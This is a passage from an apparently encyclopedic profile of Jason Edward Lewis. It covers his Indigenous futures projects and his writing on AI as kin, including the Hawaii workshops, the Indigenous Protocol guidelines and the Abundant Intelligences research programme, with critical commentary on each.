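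One objection is that hopeful pictures of the future may discourage people from fighting for it. In a 2017 lecture at Concordia, transcribed in *Indigenous Future Imaginaries and the Question of Utopia* (2019), Kristina Baudemann recounted an exchange with the filmmaker Danis Goulet about *The Hand*, a virtual reality piece IIF had helped commission. Goulet had meant to make something positive, but after Donald Trump's election she decided, "I can't do utopian, we need to fight." Baudemann took her to mean that dystopia encourages resistance, while an ideal future may not lead to change.

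The idea of utopia is also historically tied to colonialism. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave the genre its name, King Utopus founds his ideal state by colonising the people of Abraxa. European settlers later saw North America as a place to build their own ideal societies on other people's land. Some scholars conclude that an Indigenous utopia could lie only in the precolonial past. Baudemann objects that this view assumes colonialism destroyed Indigenous people's ability to imagine something better. Her main counterexample is Skawennati's *The Peacemaker Returns*, a children's film in which old Iroquois principles of peace guide relations between planets in the 23rd century.

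These objections challenge optimism more than the future imaginary itself, since Baudemann's definition includes fears and warnings as well as hopes, and so covers Goulet's dystopia too. However, Baudemann was not a detached critic, as she was a visiting researcher at Obx Labs and Lewis introduced the lecture.

### The Initiative for Indigenous Futures

The Initiative for Indigenous Futures (IIF) put this idea into practice on a much larger budget, a $2.5 million SSHRC Partnership Grant that ran from 2014 to 2021. Lewis was the director and Skawennati the partnership coordinator. IIF describes its partners as universities, schools on reserves, colleges with many Aboriginal students, community arts organisations, and independent artists and researchers across five provinces and territories. Some had worked together for decades, and the core group had already been formal partners for three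 years.

The initiative had four parts: workshops, artists' residencies, symposia and an archive. The Skins programme supplied the workshops. Artists in residence had to consider where they would like to see their people in seven generations. imagineNATIVE hosted the first of four annual symposia in Toronto on 15 September 2015 (Darian, 2016, *IIF Symposium Toronto*).

IIF also paid artists to draw their descendants seven generations from now, and distributed the images online and as postcards. It invited scholars to Montreal for lectures and recorded interviews. In one interview, *Future Imaginary Dialogue with Kim TallBear*, Lewis talked in October 2016 with TallBear, who studies science and technology in relation to Indigenous peoples.

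The most ambitious commission was *2167*, a series of virtual reality works made for Canada's 150th anniversary in 2017, in which artists imagined what the land might look like after another 150 years. IIF's partners were imagineNATIVE, the Toronto International Film Festival and the technology organisation Pinnguaq. AbTeC produced two of the works. In Scott Benesiinaabandan's *Blueberry Pie Under a Martian Sky*, a boy travels through a wormhole to the place among the stars where his Anishinabe ancestors began. *Each Branch Determined*, by the artists' collective Postcommodity, shows a burning, cratered New Mexico that looks like a war zone, but the fires are deliberate land management and the craters may be kivas, places of prayer.

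The archive, which is meant to preserve the records of Indigenous digital artists, has progressed least, and IIF's website still describes it as in its early stages. AbTeC is also working on preservation through a 2025 SSHRC grant to study how Indigenous art can move from one medium to another. Pechawis, one of the artists Lewis met at Banff, has since curated a virtual exhibition for AbTeC of works first made in formats that no longer run.

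### The research centre and the chair

AbTeC and IIF led to the Indigenous Futures Research Centre at Concordia, which Lewis co-founded and co-directs. He told Pascariu that the centre looks for stories, theories and technologies that connect Indigenous histories with the present and the seventh generation to come. It also gives Indigenous researchers a base inside the university, which Lewis had long wanted. In 2016 he told Smyth that he was sceptical of plans to "Indigenize" the whole curriculum. He would rather Concordia paid someone to spend six months of the year visiting communities, recruiting graduate students and earning their families' trust, and then gave those students places to meet.

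Lewis held his University Research Chair by January 2016. Concordia awards and funds these chairs itself, so the title reflects his own university's judgment of his work. Canada Research Chairs, such as the one TallBear held at the University of Alberta, are funded by a federal programme that has outside experts review nominees.

### Honours and influence

In 2014, Lewis became a fellow of the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation, which supports research in the social sciences and humanities. Smyth reports that the fellowship was to advance IIF. The foundation's profile also lists him as a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy. He was probably elected after early 2021, because a biography from around then, published with his talk in Policy Horizons Canada's *Horizons Talks*, mentions the Trudeau fellowship but not this one.

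His latest major award, SSHRC's 2025 Partnership Award, is for IIF. SSHRC named him one of three finalists in September and announced on 24 November that he had won the $50,000 prize, which is for further research. SSHRC's *Canada’s leading social sciences and humanities scholars celebrated for achievements in research* (2025) credits his leadership of a partnership working to "envision Indigenous futures and guide societal progress". Education News Canada reports that he is the first Concordia professor to win in this category. The award formally recognises the whole partnership, including Skawennati.

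SSHRC had also funded the work it was judging, since only partnerships it funds are eligible, though universities nominate the candidates and a jury with members from outside academia chooses the winners. In the same announcement, SSHRC's president, Ted Hewitt, said that the winners' research had directly improved community practices and public policy, but he was speaking of all five awards and gave no example from IIF. Lewis explained the future imaginary to federal public servants in his Policy Horizons talk, which shows that officials heard the idea but not that it influenced policy.

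The available figures mostly measure activity: six intensive workshops, four symposia and two festival prizes for games. Concordia adds that Lewis has mentored more than 100 undergraduate research assistants over his career, but doesn't say how many were Indigenous. There is less evidence of what happened to the people he taught. Lameman and colleagues called their evidence from the first Skins workshop anecdotal, and planned to ask the students later whether the workshop had influenced their studies or careers. By the time they published, three of the ten students were working in Lewis's lab as junior research assistants, developing the level they had built at school.

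## How did he come to work on AI, and what does he say about it?

Lewis entered the debate about AI in 2018, when he and three Indigenous colleagues argued in a prize-winning essay that people should treat intelligent machines as relatives, not tools. He then helped organise two workshops on the subject in Hawaii and edited the resulting paper. In 2023 he won a grant of more than $22 million to develop AI with Indigenous communities. He mainly argues that AI researchers work with too narrow an idea of intelligence.

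### From Indigenous media to AI

Lewis told The Good Robot that he came to AI through some 15 years of studying how Indigenous people use digital technology to tell their stories, though Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer, had advised him when he was an undergraduate. When Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota performance artist and composer, came to Concordia for her doctorate, she and Lewis did directed readings on kinship with nonhumans in Indigenous ways of knowing. Then Noelani Arista, a historian at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, suggested entering a competition for essays responding to *Resisting Reduction*, a 2017 manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Archer Pechawis, the Cree performance artist Lewis knew from Banff, joined them.

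The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) traces the essay to earlier conversations between Lewis and Arista about how Hawaiians use digital technology. The two knew each other from the Skins workshops in Honolulu. The paper also says Lewis had been on "a journey back to kanaka culture" since 2014, so the Hawaiian part of the project was personal as well as academic.

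The essay was one of ten winners from more than 260 entrants and earned its authors $10,000, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. Judges did not know who wrote the entries. The Media Lab, Ito's own institution, helped pay for the prizes, including this one for a critique of his manifesto. MIT Press published the winning essays as a book in 2021, with this one as the first chapter.

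### The case for kinship

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues agree with Ito that everything is connected, but they object that he still puts humans at the centre. For example, he wrote approvingly of an engineering association's plan to design AI around human well-being. In place of his "extended intelligence", they propose an extended "circle of relationships" that includes robot dogs, today's AI and any conscious machines that may follow.

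They want to settle the question early because designers' present assumptions will stay in the machines for decades. They also think that treating human-like beings as slaves corrupts the supposed masters. They draw on the history of scientists and preachers declaring Indigenous people non-human.

The three middle sections are in the first person, each by a different author. Judging by the order of names on the essay, Arista wrote the Hawaiian section, Pechawis the Cree one and Kite the Lakota one. Lewis therefore speaks only in the shared introduction and conclusion.

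Arista tells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body became the kalo (taro) plant, the staple food of Hawaiians. A second son took the same name, and the brothers' care for each other has fed the people ever since. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, made from kalo, is on the table. Arista coins the word ʻĀIna, a play on ʻāina (land), to suggest treating AI like anything else that nourishes people. She judges people's relationship with AI by pono, or balance, which a machine upsets if it only makes its developers richer and more powerful.

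Pechawis starts from the grammar of Plains Cree, which sorts things into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate, a record or a radio is not, and certain toys become animate when a child plays with them. Animate and inanimate things both have a place in the circle of kinship. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether AI could join the circle, Goulet began working out how to address an AI. One that was a younger sibling would be *nisîmis*, and one that was an older sister would be *nimis*.

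For Kite, a relationship with AI begins with stones, which her grandfather regarded as ancestors who see, know and want to help. Computers are made from minerals, so anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the stones and the mines. She also describes the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives, in which a person who wants kinship must provide feasts and give away possessions.

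These sections justify kinship in different ways. Pechawis imagines conscious machines that might learn Cree and attend ceremonies, but Kite considers it irrelevant whether an entity is intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. Her argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on machine consciousness, which all four authors thought was a long way off. The same reasoning applies to a bicycle, so it also gives AI no special status.

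### Objections to AI as kin

Some of the first objections came from Pechawis's friends. When he raised the idea at a dinner party in early 2018, most of the guests, who were largely Native and from several nations, opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that people had already advanced AI as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Goulet said yes, but with a proviso, and he expected many Cree people to refuse outright.

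Pechawis called the guests' concerns valid but said that in Cree understanding the machines are still kin, and that people should imagine the relationship "based not on fear but on love". His reply explains why AI might belong in the family, but it doesn't address the worry about the companies that own it. Kite comes closer to addressing it, because she thinks nobody can treat AI well while ignoring the exploitation involved in making it.

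Another danger is generalising across Indigenous peoples. Lewis and colleagues write that none of them speaks for a community and that there is no single Indigenous epistemology (theory of knowledge). For example, Lewis told The Good Robot that Kite's people believe all stones can speak but only some will speak to you, while in other traditions stones are not relations at all.

This is a better defense of the three middle sections than of the introduction, where the authors say that Indigenous epistemologies are "much better at respectfully accommodating the non-human". Three examples cannot establish a comparison between two such enormous groups of traditions.

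### The Hawaii workshops

None of the four wanted to represent a whole people, so they looked for more perspectives. Thirty-five people accepted invitations to two workshops on the island of Oʻahu, on 1–2 March and from 26 May to 2 June 2019. Lewis organised the first with Angie Abdilla, who runs an Indigenous consultancy in Australia, and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Hawaiian researcher at Oxford, along with Arista, Kite and Michelle Brown. The main funder was CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

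Most participants were Indigenous people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. They included engineers, artists, language keepers and policy experts, a mix Lewis had learned to value at the Institute for Research on Learning. Abdilla's firm, Old Ways, New, says there were forty "Indigenous technologists", but the working group's figure is probably more accurate because its report includes biographies of the participants and mentions several non-Indigenous guests.

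The first workshop opened with a Hawaiian ʻawa ceremony. Many participants worried that outsiders would misuse traditional knowledge, so the group agreed to keep its recordings private and to let everyone review the paper before publication. They then imagined their own communities gathering around an AI object 50 to 100 years from now, an exercise similar to Lewis's earlier work on the future imaginary. They also discussed the *skabe*, an unobtrusive helper at Anishinaabe ceremonies, as a model for AI that would be neither a slave, as in *Blade Runner*, nor a tyrant, as in *Terminator*.

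At the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days on Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises objects and gives their Hawaiian names. The team had trouble with existing software modules, which were designed for non-Indigenous ways of using language, and with digital dictionaries, which often had flaws dating from the colonial period.

### What the position paper asks of designers

The Initiative for Indigenous Futures and CIFAR published the resulting position paper, dated 30 January 2020. Davidson (2020) announced it for CIFAR that July. Lewis edited the paper and contributed an essay and *Quartet*, a sequence of poems in which young Hawaiians grow up alongside three AIs. One AI draws on Hawaiian ideas of land and family, another on the Blackfoot language's emphasis on flow instead of objects, and the third on an octopus's nervous system.

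The paper's seven guidelines rely on the Indigenous sense of protocol, which means the customs for properly entering and keeping a relationship with people or other beings.

| Guideline | What designers should do |
|---|---|
| Locality | Work with specific communities and help care for them, while staying connected to global concerns |
| Relationality and reciprocity | Build in an understanding of how humans and nonhumans depend on one another |
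| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Answer first to the community the system serves |
| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base rules on the use, role and rights of AI on Indigenous protocols |
| Cultural nature of computing | Recognise their own cultural assumptions and make room for others |
| Ethics across the "extended stack" | Avoid harm at every stage, from extracting materials to returning them to the earth |
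| Data sovereignty | Let Indigenous communities control how others collect, share and use their data |

The data guideline is the easiest to apply, because a community can check whether it gave permission. The "extended stack" is much harder to apply, because a ban on harm at every stage from mining onward would rule out most existing computers, and the guidelines include no way to weigh one harm against another. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group calls the guidelines a first version and warns that they cannot replace a relationship with a particular community.

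### Local technology and systemic bias

In the January 2022 interview with The Good Robot, Lewis defined good technology as "responsive to local conditions". He accepts that technologies built for hundreds of millions of people have brought great benefits, but thinks they have overwritten much that matters to smaller groups. For him, "local" can include distant people who share values and causes. Lewis, who is in Montreal, feels a sense of community with a Cree person from Winnipeg or a Māori person in New Zealand.

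He also objects to engineers defining bias as a skew in the data that they can correct mathematically. He argues that a system with clean data and a sound algorithm can still have unjust effects, and gives the example of British surveillance cameras. Facial recognition might work perfectly, but somebody has already decided that it is acceptable to watch a whole town, and Lewis sees the bias in that decision. In an earlier text, which the host Eleanor Drage read aloud, he attributed AI bias to knowledge systems "designed over centuries to benefit white men first and foremost".

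The camera example shows that accuracy is not enough, but accuracy still matters. A camera that misidentifies one group more often does additional harm, which engineers can reduce. Lewis also uses the word "bias" beyond its usual meaning, since watching everyone equally may be wrong without being biased.

Lewis wants Indigenous people to adapt AI tools rather than reject them, and later to build their own from the ground up. He said they have survived by adopting new technologies and inventing their own. One knowledge keeper told him that machine learning, which finds patterns too large or small for people to see, was not so different from having a vision.

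### Abundant Intelligences

In *From Impoverished Intelligence to Abundant Intelligences*, Lewis (2021) argued that the AI industry and its academic partners have an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem. He means that biased systems are symptoms of a narrow view of what counts as knowledge. The research programme Abundant Intelligences developed from this argument and from the workshops, and many workshop participants helped write the grant proposal.

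According to SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI*, Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund awarded the programme more than $22 million over six years. Lewis leads it with Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University in New Zealand who also contributed to the position paper. The team began with 37 co-investigators and collaborators from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organisations. The MacArthur Foundation's grant listing, *Concordia University*, records a further $500,000 from 2023.

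Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) set out the theory and the plan in *Abundant intelligences*, an article in the journal *AI & Society*. Their main target is a 2007 definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Lewis and his co-authors like the attention to environments but object that the definition still treats intelligence as the property of a single, self-contained agent. They argue that intelligence depends on relationships that exist before the agent arrives, because a community decides which actions count as intelligent. Lewis told SSHRC that in the team's cultures a purely rational, self-serving agent would seem selfish, foolish and "not intelligent".

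A defender of Legg and Hutter could reply that a wide range of environments includes communities, and that an agent with social goals would have to cooperate. That answers part of the criticism, but the definition still doesn't specify who chooses the goals.

The article also criticizes the definition's origins. Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 public statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which also made claims about racial differences in IQ. She had sent it to 131 researchers, and 52 signed it. But Legg and Hutter said they did not fully agree with her, and a definition can be useful whatever its author believed. The argument about relationships is stronger because it doesn't depend on this history.

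The programme has three strands, called axes. Integrations looks for ways to combine Indigenous and mainstream research methods, Imaginaries develops visions of Indigenous AI, and Intelligences turns them into prototypes. The work takes place in local "pods", of which there were four in 2024, with at least two more planned:

- A Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee pod at the University of Lethbridge and Western University in Canada is working on AI that can learn from stories in speech, song and poetry.
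- The Hawaiian pod, at the University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu, is designing tools for decisions about soil health that combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of the land.
- In New Zealand, a Māori pod is studying how AI could support language, health and genealogical connections.
- At Bard College in New York State, the Lakota pod is exploring wearable devices and the use of AI with dreams.

Each project is meant to pass through six phases: understand, imagine, formalize, develop, implement and integrate. Formalizing is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because it means putting a community's knowledge into a form a machine can process, and Lewis and colleagues criticise Western science for abstracting from lived experience. They admit that the gap may be too wide to bridge, and that many communities are wary of sharing knowledge with universities and companies. To make sharing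 less risky, they plan agreements that let communities keep their rights and share decisions about how others use their knowledge.

Some critics of AI would rather build less of it, partly because of its environmental impact. The article argues in response that existing elites will keep control if Indigenous people stay out, and that both sides want just and sustainable technology. This is a good reason to take part in design, but it does not address how much energy the programme's own systems would use.

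The 2024 article describes intended outcomes and gives no test results. In November 2025, Education News Canada listed the programme among those Lewis leads but did not name a finished system.

### Forecasts and values

Lewis made his best-known remarks on the limits of machine learning in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. He said the field had reduced intelligence to one very narrow approach, and that none of the standard models could handle what it takes to act well for oneself, one's community and one's territory. Machine-learning systems have since taken on a much wider range of intellectual work, so his remarks are a poor guide to what they can do now.

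His claim about values has held up better. Lewis said that being an intelligent member of the Hawaiian community differs from being an intelligent member of American society. A more capable model might describe both standards accurately, but someone would still have to decide which one it should follow and whose data it could learn from.

The 2024 article also predicts that drawing on more knowledge systems will make AI more effective as well as fairer. This is still an untested hypothesis, but the pods could test it by comparing their prototypes with conventional ones, for instance in soil management.

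### Extinction risk and alignment

Drage introduced the 2022 interview by promising to discuss "why mainstream Western modes of building technology might actually land us with Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Lewis himself never mentions Skynet in the conversation.

Skynet also comes up in Pechawis's section of the 2018 essay, where he writes that he is not worried about "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet to destroy humanity". He fears powerful AIs that work for governments and corporations and act on the values behind genocide and environmental collapse. Lewis put his name to the whole essay, but Pechawis wrote this passage in the first person, and it doesn't show how Lewis himself estimates the risk.

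The dangers Lewis and his co-authors name in their 2024 article are entrenched inequality, inescapable surveillance and racial injustice. Lewis takes no position on human extinction in that article, the interview or the essay's shared sections. He also doesn't assess alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Some of his aims overlap with alignment. He told Davidson in 2020 that people should treat AI systems with respect "and teach them to treat us with respect". The 2024 article calls for humans to guide the training of AI agents so that the agents' objectives include human needs and values. It also calls for new methods to "prioritize human well-being", a goal that he and his co-authors had criticised Ito for endorsing six years earlier.
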